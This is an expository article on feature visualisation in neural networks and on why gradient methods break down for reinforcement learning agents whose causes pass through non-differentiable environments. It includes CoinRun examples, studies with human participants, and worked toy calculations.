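# Feature visualisation for reinforcement learning agents in environments that cannot be differentiated

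## Networks, gradients and agents: the background

Feature visualisation is a method for studying artificial neural networks. A researcher picks one part of a network, often a single neuron, and makes or finds inputs that activate it strongly. What these inputs have in common is a clue to what the neuron detects. The researcher usually makes the inputs using gradients, which show how to alter an input so that the neuron responds more. This works well on networks that classify photographs. It is harder with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to act in a game, a simulator or the physical world. An agent's input at any moment depends partly on its earlier actions.

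### Neurons, gradients and backpropagation

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes other numbers from it. Pictures are easy to write as such a list. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 30,000 in all (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). The network passes this list through a series of layers, each made up of many neurons.

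A neuron is a small calculation. It takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products; *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls this weighted sum the neuron's input. The neuron then applies a fixed function to the sum, and the result is its activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. To say that a neuron "fires" means only that its activation is high. If $x^{(\ell)}$ stands for the activations in layer $\ell$, $W^{(\ell)}$ for the weights leading into that layer and $\sigma$ for the fixed function, then (leaving out the constants that most networks also add)

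$$y^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} x^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad x^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(y^{(\ell)}\big),$$

with $x^{(0)}$ as the input itself. Training sets the weights. Feature visualisation normally starts after training and leaves them alone. It can also target a direction, a weighted combination of neurons in one layer that the researcher treats as a single unit.

The gradient gives the effect of every input number on one chosen neuron at once. It is a list with one entry per input number, and each entry is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes when that number rises slightly and the others stay fixed. An entry of 7 means that raising the number by 0.01 raises the activation by about 0.07. Measuring these effects by nudging the numbers one at a time would take 30,000 reruns of the network for Hanada's picture.

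Backpropagation is the standard way to compute this list. It rests on the chain rule of calculus: where one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third, the rates multiply, and where there are several routes from the first to the third, the products add. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) writes the procedure as two steps per layer. With a star marking the gradient of the final quantity with respect to the starred one,

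$$y_*^{(\ell)} = x_*^{(\ell)} \odot \sigma'\big(y^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad x_*^{(\ell-1)} = \big(W^{(\ell)}\big)^{\top} y_*^{(\ell)}.$$

The first step multiplies each neuron's entry by the slope of its fixed function. The second sends the results back along the same weights to the previous layer. In training, the final quantity is a loss, a number that measures the network's error, but the rule works equally well for the activation of a neuron in the middle of the network. The researcher sets the starred entry of that neuron to 1, sets those of the other neurons in its layer to 0, and repeats the two steps down to layer 0. The result is the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the input.

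In a toy network, two inputs $p$ and $q$ feed two ReLU neurons, the first with the sum $2p - q$ and the second with the sum $p + q$. The chosen neuron adds three times the first neuron's activation to the second's. At $p = 1$, $q = 0.5$, both hidden neurons have an activation of 1.5 and the chosen neuron has 6. The gradient for $p$ is $3 \times 2$ through the first neuron plus $1 \times 1$ through the second, or 7. The gradient for $q$ is $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 = -2$. At $p = 0.2$, $q = 1$, the first neuron's sum is negative, where the ReLU is flat, so that neuron contributes nothing to the gradient. The gradient is then 1 for both inputs, and raising $q$ excites the chosen neuron instead of inhibiting it. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) explains that backpropagation assigns a neuron a signal only so far as the neuron influenced the next layer and was active enough for that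 influence to matter. A gradient therefore holds near the input where it was computed and may mislead further away.

*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) points out that "backpropagation" strictly means only the computation of gradients, not their later use, though people often use the word for the whole of training. The narrow sense is the useful one here because feature visualisation uses the gradient to change the input. For both training and feature visualisation, every step between the input and the neuron needs a slope that the researcher can calculate. A process with this property is differentiable. Designers make ordinary networks differentiable so that they can be trained.

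### The agent and its environment

An image classifier receives a picture, gives an answer and is finished. An agent goes round a loop. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the loop with an internal state on the agent's side and a separate world state on the other, and a slightly simplified version of his scheme is enough:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \quad w_{t+1} = M(w_t, a_t), \quad o_{t+1} = O(w_{t+1}).$$

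At timestep $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a frame of a video game. The network combines it with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, its memory from the previous timestep, to produce a new hidden state $h_t$. From this the network computes a probability for each available action, and the software draws one action $a_t$ at random according to those probabilities. In response, the environment, meaning everything outside the network, moves from its state $w_t$ to a new state $w_{t+1}$, possibly with some randomness of its own. The next observation usually shows only part of this new state. Murphy gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each calling for a different action.

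The function $\pi$ is the policy: the network's probabilities over actions, given what it has to go on. Alongside it many agents compute a value function, an estimate of future reward. The reward is a number that the environment hands out at each step, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates the two by their time span, with reward measuring immediate performance and value measuring performance in the long run. In Murphy's notation the value is the expected size of

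$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In agents where one network computes both, the value and the score for each action are simply neurons in its last layer. So a researcher can ask what drives the value up, or what triggers a jump, in the same way as for any neuron deeper inside. The record of one stretch of this loop, with its observations, actions and states in order, is a rollout. Murphy's word for it is trajectory.

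In a feedforward agent, the activations at time $t$ depend only on the current observation. A recurrent agent also feeds its previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ back into the network, so a frame from twenty steps ago can still affect a neuron now. Recurrence alone does not prevent backpropagation. If we copy the network once for each timestep and connect each copy to the next, we get one deep network that uses the same weights at every timestep. Applying backpropagation to this network is called backpropagation through time.

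A common compromise is frame stacking, in which a feedforward network receives the last few frames as one observation. The agent then sees a fixed number of recent frames and has no memory of earlier ones.

### Atari games and CoinRun

Most of the relevant experiments use one of two test beds. The older is a set of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that runs these games in an emulator and presents each one as a standard reinforcement learning problem. By default, an observation is one screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in up to 128 colours. The agent chooses among 18 joystick actions, and the reward is typically the change in the score. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent must pick up swimmers and return to the surface before the air runs out. The software can also save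 and restore the complete state of a game, so a researcher can try different actions from the same moment.

The games became a common benchmark for learning agents. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) credits Deep Q-Networks (2015) as the first method to reach human-level control in a large fraction of them.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built the other test bed, CoinRun, because they suspected that agents were memorising the games on which they trained. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent's character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right. Stationary buzzsaws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms along the way can all kill the character, but it can land safely on boxes. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies, when it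 reaches the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps. The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on its character, so most of the level is out of view at any time.

Because only the coin pays, the value function in CoinRun has an unusually plain meaning. It estimates how likely the agent is to reach the coin, with a deduction for delay. At the discount factor that Cobbe and colleagues used, 0.999, a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 50 steps is worth about 95% of its full reward, and one 500 steps away about 61%. (An optimal agent needs somewhere between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level.)

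A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so the supply of levels is practically endless. In one comparison by Cobbe and colleagues, agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones, whereas agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 98% of new ones. Training on many levels should favour a network that recognises a buzzsaw wherever it appears over one that has memorised the layout.

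A single still frame cannot show whether a character in mid-air is rising or falling, and the agent needs to know this to act well. CoinRun's designers listed three remedies: a recurrent network, frame stacking, or two small squares in the corner of the image, shaded to show horizontal and vertical velocity. They used the squares for their main results because agents learned fastest with them. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) later included CoinRun, without the squares, in Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels. Two studies of "a CoinRun agent" may therefore involve networks that receive different information.

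Some agents use recurrent networks. Those in *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pass each frame through a convolutional network, a design suited to images, and then through a long short-term memory (LSTM) of 256 units, which carries the hidden state from step to step. Two further layers output the policy and the value. However, agents may not need much memory in common test environments. In the standard Procgen games, according to the 2019 paper by Cobbe and colleagues, agents without recurrence do about as well as agents with it, and on Atari a small stack of frames is generally enough for optimal play. Both are therefore better suited to studying how an agent reacts to what is, or recently was, on the screen than to studying long-term memory. Procgen also has variants that need more memory, including a version of CoinRun with larger levels.

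### Generative models

A 64-by-64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and almost every choice of those numbers looks like static rather than a frame of CoinRun. A generative model is a network that produces realistic data, such as images or whole stretches of play. It typically works from a latent vector, a short list of numbers that determines one sample. A small change to the vector usually produces a small change in the sample.

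The most important kind here is the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses data into a latent vector and a decoder approximately reconstructs the data from that vector. A plain autoencoder maps each example to a single point, whereas a VAE's encoder produces a small spread of possible vectors. The spreads of neighbouring examples overlap, so vectors that match no recorded example still tend to decode into something plausible. After training, a researcher can feed chosen vectors to the decoder without using the encoder. Because the decoder is a neural network, gradients can pass back through it from the finished sample to the latent vector.

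### What makes this neuron fire now?

The problem is to find which earlier inputs and events make a given neuron in an agent fire at a given moment. For example, a neuron in a CoinRun agent might fire at the twentieth timestep, when a buzzsaw is just ahead. Backpropagation through the network can identify the buzzsaw's pixels in the current frame. If the agent is recurrent, backpropagation can also find traces of earlier frames in the hidden state. But the buzzsaw is in the frame partly because the agent spent nineteen steps running to the right, and backpropagation cannot trace how those steps changed the frame because the game is not differentiable.

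A team at the 2021 AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which newcomers to the field spend some months on a joint research project, built its project on this observation. Lee Sharkey, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick explain that causes in an agent run through the environment as well as the network, and that the environment is typically not differentiable. Slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, show a recurrent network beside a recurrent agent, and the agent's diagram has an extra box for the environment. The team's unfinished article, *Saliency as causality*, notes that gradient methods work in principle for recurrent networks, thanks to backpropagation through time, so on the team's account memory alone is not the obstacle.

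## How feature visualisation works in a feedforward network

Researchers developed feature visualisation on networks that don't act in an environment, so backpropagation covers every step between the picture and the neuron. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) set out the basic method, which they called activation maximisation, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. The simplest way to learn what activates a neuron is to run pictures through the network and keep those that activate it most. Erhan and colleagues saw two difficulties with these dataset examples. It is unclear how many to keep, and hard to tell what they have in common, since only part of each picture may affect the neuron. They proposed constructing a picture instead.

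### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a target. This can be a single neuron, but in image networks it is more often a channel. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and the neurons that share one such set form a channel. A channel for vertical edges, for example, contains one neuron for each place where an edge might be. The target can also be a direction, or the score that a classifier gives to one class. With $a(x)$ for the target's activation on the image $x$, the aim is to find

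$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a regulariser, a number that is large for images the researcher wants to discourage, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. The search then runs as follows:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run the network forwards and compute $a(x)$.
3. Backpropagate from the target to the image, which gives the gradient for every pixel.
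4. Take a small step uphill, $x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising or a fixed number of steps has passed.

In the toy network of the previous section, the chosen neuron had an activation of 6 at $p = 1$, $q = 0.5$, and a gradient of 7 for $p$ and −2 for $q$. A step of size 0.01 moves the input to $p = 1.07$, $q = 0.48$ and raises the activation to 6.53. Without a regulariser, gradient ascent never stops, because larger inputs always give larger activations. To prevent this, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to the average size of the images in their dataset. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) subtracted a penalty $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared pixel values. With $\lambda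 = 1$, ascent in the toy network stops at $p = 3.5$, $q = -1$, where the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the activation.

Hill-climbing can get stuck on a minor peak, so the result might depend on the starting noise. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit, in networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of photographs. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the input.

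Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a much larger network, a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They maximised the raw score of a class rather than its probability, because the probability of "goose" also rises when the scores of all other classes fall. They tried maximising probabilities too, but the images looked worse. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report the same result in *Feature Visualization* (2017), but suspect the reason may be that probabilities are harder to optimise.

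Simonyan and colleagues also described saliency maps, which are easy to confuse with feature visualisation. To make one, they took a real photograph, computed the gradient of its class score once, and marked the pixels where the gradient was largest. A saliency map is a form of attribution and concerns a single photograph, whereas feature visualisation shows what a neuron responds to in general.

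### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

Optimising only for a high activation usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns, because many small changes to the input can add up to a large effect. A CoinRun frame, for example, consists of 12,288 numbers. If a typical gradient entry is only 0.01 in size, shifting every number by 0.1 in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about 12, as long as the gradient stays about the same. No pixel changes much, and the shifts together form no recognisable shape.

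The design of the network adds to the problem. Many convolutional networks shrink the image by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones. According to Olah and colleagues, each layer that does this leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it passes back through the network, and the steps uphill add this pattern to the image. They say nobody fully understands the noise. It seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with barely noticeable changes made to cause a classifier to get them wrong.

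*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) calls such results "fooling" images and attributes them to the vast number of possible images, of which only a tiny fraction are natural. The optimiser has worked correctly, since these images do make the neuron fire. But the network will hardly ever receive such images in use, so they are a poor guide to what the neuron does there.

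### Keeping the image realistic

One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. The usual penalty, total variation, adds up these differences over the whole image, so noisy areas score high and smooth areas score low. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, because these are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels too. Because earlier images were hard to recognise, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularisers to get clearer ones.

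Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that the search favours images with a high activation on average over many small changes. A dog's ear still produces a high activation after it moves by two pixels, but a pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid no longer does. Olah and colleagues found that even small transformations help a great deal.

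The researcher can also change which numbers the optimiser adjusts. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, with broad waves giving the overall light and dark and fine waves giving the detail. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the image as $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)$, where $z$ holds the strengths and positions of the waves, and apply gradient ascent to $z$. Olah and colleagues also scale the waves to match natural images, in which broad waves are much stronger than fine ones, so that a step of a given size changes the broad shapes most. They separate the colours in a similar way. The possible images and the peaks stay the same, but the search tends to reach different peaks. Olah and colleagues were not sure whether the method does more than speed up the search.

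Their standard recipe combines the Fourier basis with random transformations over 2,560 steps. At each step, the software pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Most of the later experiments test this method.

The strongest remedy is a generative model. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the best latent vector $z$ to feed to a generator $G$:

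$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; \big[a(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.005.$$

Backpropagation continues from the image through the generator, and only $z$ changes, so the search can reach only images that the generator can produce. Earlier researchers had trained this generator to rebuild photographs from the activations in one layer of the classifier CaffeNet, while a second network tried to tell the rebuilt pictures from real ones. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each entry of $z$ within a range typical of real photographs. The resulting images look almost like photographs. The generator also worked well for a network of nearly the same design trained on pictures of places, but image quality fell for networks whose design differed more from CaffeNet's.

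With weak regularisation the image may be noise, and with strong regularisation it may be unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the regulariser. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires for photographs of lawn mowers on grass. They reason that if a synthesised image also contains grass, the neuron has probably learned to respond to grass as well. This inference is safe only if the generator does not tend to put grass under lawn mowers regardless of the neuron. They report evidence that the overall structure of their images does not come from the generator. However, they also chose their settings for the best-looking pictures, which do not necessarily activate the neuron most strongly, since they found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the neuron.

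### What the method found in InceptionV1

The best-studied example is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of the article by Olah and colleagues, summarises the progression through the layers from edges to textures, patterns and then parts of objects. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes neurons in the middle of the network that detect buttons, patches of cloth and buildings.

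A single optimised image can give a narrow impression of what a unit responds to, so Olah and colleagues often optimised several at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. For unit 97 in a middle layer named mixed4a, this produced four different curved patterns. Unit 143 in the same layer at first seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, because the single image contained eyes and downward curves. The varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon that resembled dog fur in colour and texture.

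Other units have no simple description. One in layer mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars. Cases like this made Olah and colleagues doubt that single neurons are the right units to study, so they also tried directions in activation space. Random directions often looked meaningful, but less often than single neurons. More recent work finds directions using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from only a few features at a time. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to such features, using random transformations and penalties on large pixel values and total variation.

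The progression also appears in other networks. Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 steps of their Fourier method on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which relates all parts of an image to one another from the first layer. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, early layers produced edges and fine textures, middle layers produced grids and honeycombs, and late layers produced fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. The transformer's images were more diffuse. But researchers wrote these descriptions by looking at the images, and a plausible description may not help anyone predict what a neuron will do.

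### Do the pictures help people predict activations?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with InceptionV1. For a given channel, participants studied a set of reference images that activated it strongly and a set that activated it weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and chose the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In some trials the references were synthetic images made by the method of Olah and colleagues, and in others they were natural photographs from ImageNet, which the experimenters intended as a baseline.

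The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with natural ones. They were also more confident with natural references and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without references they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, with 72% accuracy for synthetic references and 91% for natural ones. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to about 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a natural one. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on channels that the experimenters had picked for their clear visualisations than on randomly chosen ones.

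One could object that natural references had an unfair advantage, since the test photographs were natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that users of the method want to understand natural inputs. This seems right for a classifier that will only process photographs, but the reply doesn't settle whether synthetic images are better for predicting the response to unusual inputs.

Another strength claimed for synthetic images is that they show which feature activates a unit, rather than features that merely appear alongside it. Dog eyes nearly always come with dog faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim with 323 crowd workers and two experts in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, then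 used a grey or coloured square to hide the part that mattered most to the unit in one copy and the part that mattered least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. They scored 68% with synthetic references and 60% with none. Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the important part all gave 66% or 67%. Synthetic images therefore helped, but they had no clear advantage over the other references, even though the task tested their claimed strength.

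Results from InceptionV1 might not hold for other networks, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. Natural photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network where they compared the two. Synthetic images worked better for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary counterpart, as one would expect if adversarial patterns are part of the problem, but photographs still helped more.

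Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had so far tested with the most extreme photographs in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, they instead used photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores with natural references dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic references fell almost to chance. An image that shows what activates a unit most may therefore reveal little about how the unit responds to photographs that activate it somewhat less.

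### How a visualisation can mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) presents networks built so that their visualisations have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. One construction adds a few neurons to InceptionV1. Suppose the last layer has one neuron for feathers and another for doughnuts. A small added classifier distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. When the input is a photograph, the classifier pushes the doughnut route below zero, so its ReLU outputs zero, and a new output neuron copies the feather neuron. When the input is synthetic, the classifier shuts off the feather route and the new neuron copies the doughnut neuron. Gradient ascent starts from noise, so the gradient only ever flows through the doughnut route. A researcher who visualises the new neuron will therefore see doughnuts, although it responds to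 feathers in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second construction, which needs no classifier, adds units that are inactive on all photographs and determine the output only when a neuron's activation is higher than any photograph produces. This works because synthetic images usually activate a neuron far more than any photograph does. They used this construction to give all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, nearly identical visualisations without any loss of accuracy.

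This requires someone to tamper with the network, so it mainly concerns outside auditors. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualised its class neurons and fed the images back in. If a visualisation of the cat neuron captures what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons throughout the network as a photograph of a cat. They measured this similarity in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only after that. The test covers only class neurons, one network and one method, but the method is the standard one and InceptionV1 is the network where it had its greatest success.

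Geirhos and colleagues also showed that even a perfect visualisation, one that delivered the exact inputs with the highest and lowest activation, would guarantee very little about a neuron's response to other inputs. For example, two neurons with a single input between 0 and 1 could both have their lowest activation, 0, at input 0 and their highest, 1, at input 1. The first stays near 0 until the input reaches 0.99 and then rises sharply, while the second rises sharply at once and stays near 1. Their visualisations are identical, yet at an input of 0.5 the first neuron's activation is close to 0 and the second's is close to 1. The paper proves that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two extremes can guarantee to tell even whether a new input's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range. A guarantee is possible only with strong prior knowledge of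 the function, for instance that it is a straight line in one variable.

Feature visualisation can still be useful without a guarantee, and people in Borowski's experiments did far better than chance. Visualisations may also be more reliable for trained networks than in the worst case. But the near-chance scores at the 99th percentile suggest that the gap between the peak and the rest of the activation range matters in practice too. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always together with dataset examples.

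### Newer methods

In much of the recent work, researchers accept the criticism and try to keep the images closer to natural ones. MACO, a method from 2023, builds on the Fourier approach. It holds the strength of every wave fixed and optimises only the phases, which determine where the waves line up (*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, 2025). The fixed strengths come from natural images, so the search cannot add more fine detail than photographs contain.

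*VITAL* (2025) instead works inside the network, pushing the activations that the synthetic image produces towards the distribution that real images produce. This is directly relevant to the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues measured. In its tests, it outperformed MACO when the visualised network had to recognise the class in the image, and outperformed all the compared methods when a separate model judged. In two user studies, people also found its images better descriptions of given labels or images. This does not show that the images help people predict activations, the task on which photographs had done better. *VITAL* acknowledges that the field has no agreed measure of success, and some of its images look like paintings.

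*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that any hand-designed regulariser may introduce an outside bias, and it proposes a method, EnergyDPS, to avoid this. It also argues for synthesis over dataset search, because searching takes a great deal of computation and may miss informative images that no dataset contains. The choice between synthetic images and photographs is still open, although the experiments with people favour photographs for predicting responses to ordinary inputs.

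### What the method needs

Gradient-based visualisation requires a differentiable path from the input to the neuron. Erhan and colleagues proposed their technique for any network in which this gradient can be computed. An agent's network meets this condition when the input is a single frame, but a path that runs through the game is not differentiable.

Feature visualisation also needs a way to keep inputs close to realistic ones. For photographs, researchers could use years of work on what natural images look like, large datasets and existing generators. Frames from a game have different statistics, and the standard method often fails on game-playing networks even when the gradient is available. This is one reason to train a generator on the game's own frames.

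## Where the gradient stops: causes that pass through the environment

In an agent, a cause can reach a neuron by routes inside the network or by routes that leave it and come back through the game. Four functions are enough to show which of these routes backpropagation can follow. Leaving randomness aside for the moment, Murphy's loop becomes

$$o_t = g(s_t), \qquad h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = E(s_t, a_t).$$

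$s_t$ is the environment's state, and $\pi$ returns an action rather than a list of probabilities. $f$ and $\pi$ are parts of the network, so their derivatives are available, while $g$ and $E$ belong to the game, the simulator or the physical world.

### Three routes to a later activation

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the state at step 1 affects a neuron in the hidden state at step 2. That hidden state depends on $h_1$ and on $o_2$, and both of these depend on $s_1$. If $f_h$ stands for the rate at which $f$ changes with the hidden state, and the other subscripts work in the same way, the chain rule gives

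$$\frac{dh_2}{ds_1} = \underbrace{f_h \, f_o \, g_s}_{\text{memory}} \;+\; \underbrace{f_o \, g_s \, E_s}_{\text{persistence}} \;+\; \underbrace{f_o \, g_s \, E_a \, \pi_h \, f_o \, g_s}_{\text{action}}.$$

Each factor takes its value at the step where it occurs, and in a real network the factors are matrices. In CoinRun, the memory route carries what the network retains from seeing a buzzsaw one frame ago. The persistence route exists because the buzzsaw is still there in the next frame. The action route exists because seeing the buzzsaw made the agent jump, which changed the next frame.

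Backpropagation through time covers the memory route back to the first frame. The persistence and action routes need derivatives of $E$ and $g$. The derivatives along a route are multiplied together, so if one is missing, the gradient through that route can't be computed. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) state the general requirement in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that each link must have a derivative along every route that runs from the input through non-random steps.

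The researcher could also ask about the frame $o_1$ instead of the state behind it. The persistence route then disappears, because editing a frame does not move the buzzsaw. The memory and action routes remain, and the action route still runs through $E$ and $g$.

Over more timesteps, the routes combine. For example, a cause can stay in the hidden state for three steps, pass into the environment through an action, stay there for two steps and return in a frame. There are 3 routes from the first state to the hidden state at step 2, 8 at step 3 and 21 at step 4. At step 20, when the buzzsaw neuron from the earlier example fires, there are 102,334,155, and only one of them stays inside the agent after the first frame. The count does not measure how much each route matters, and many will contribute almost nothing.

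The mathematics is standard for environments that can be differentiated. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of physics simulators that supply derivatives, expresses the effect of the starting state on the final one as a product of matrices, one per timestep. The same product can include a controller that reacts to the state. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015) used such products to train agents in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*. Their agents observe the full state and have no hidden state, so there is no memory route and the factor for each step is $E_s + E_a \pi_s$, where the first term is persistence and the second is action. When they did not know the environment's equations, they trained a model of the environment and differentiated the model.

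Most methods train an agent without the game's derivatives by using score-function estimates of how the agent's weights affect the average reward. These estimates require only sampled outcomes.

### The light switch

*Saliency as causality* gives a simple case of the action route. An agent presses a light switch, the light comes on, and the agent's visual neurons fire. The press caused them to fire through the wiring in the wall, which the formula represents by $E_a$. No connection inside the agent runs from the action neurons to the visual neurons, so if the researcher records the frames and backpropagates from a visual neuron through the network, the computed effect of the press on the next frame is zero.

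A missing route can do more damage than hiding a cause. In the following toy agent, every quantity is a single number:

$$o_t = s_t, \quad s_1 = s, \quad h_0 = 0, \quad h_t = -0.5\,h_{t-1} + o_t, \quad a_t = 2h_t, \quad s_{t+1} = 0.8\,s_t + 0.3\,a_t.$$

Starting from $s = 1$, the agent has $h_1 = 1$ and takes the action $a_1 = 2$. The environment moves to $s_2 = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$, and the new hidden state is $h_2 = -0.5 + 1.4 = 0.9$. For any starting state $s$, $h_2 = 0.9s$, so the true derivative is $+0.9$. Memory contributes $-0.5$ to it, persistence $+0.8$ and action $+0.6$.

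Suppose the researcher has a recording of this run and treats $o_2 = 1.4$ as a constant. $h_2$ then depends on $s$ only through memory, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is $-0.5$, which has the wrong sign. Gradient ascent on $h_2$ would therefore lower $s$. According to this gradient, lowering $s$ from 1 to 0.9 should raise $h_2$ from 0.9 to 0.95, but in the actual loop $h_2$ falls to 0.81.

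The error does not shrink with time. At step 3 the true derivative is 1.21 and the one from recorded frames is 0.25. At step 4 they are about 1.45 and −0.125. The agreement in sign at step 3 is an accident, since the memory route halves and changes sign at every step while the full derivative grows. (Growth of this kind can get out of hand over long rollouts, which is a problem in its own right.)

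If the researcher changes only the first frame and leaves the state alone, the correct derivative at step 2 is $-0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1$. The buzzsaw's effect on the neuron therefore differs from the effect of its picture, and holding the later frames constant gives neither.

These numbers are contrived. In a real agent the three routes may well point the same way, and the memory route would then be a weak but usable guide. But the researcher cannot tell from the recorded frames alone whether the routes agree.

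### When the exact gradient is no help

The linear environment in this example is easy to repair. Once someone supplies the derivatives 0.8 and 0.3, backpropagation gives the right answer. A switch is harder. Keep the same agent, restrict $s$ to the range from 0 to 1, and let the environment be

$$s_2 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_1 > 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent's action is $a_1 = 2s$, so the lamp comes on when $s$ is above 0.5. The hidden state is $h_2 = 1 - 0.5s$ when the lamp is on and $h_2 = -0.5s$ when it is off. Therefore $h_2$ is highest, close to 0.75, when $s$ is just above 0.5.

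At $s = 0.4$ the hidden state is −0.2. A slightly harder press still leaves the lamp off, so the action route contributes zero. Persistence also contributes zero, because the old state does not affect the lamp directly. The complete and exact gradient is therefore −0.5, which points away from the maximum. Gradient ascent lowers $s$ until it reaches 0, where $h_2$ is 0.

Starting above the threshold helps only at first. From $s = 0.9$, following the gradient lowers $s$ towards 0.5 and raises $h_2$ to nearly 0.75. But the gradient contains no information about the drop at the threshold, and the next step crosses it, where $h_2$ falls to about −0.25.

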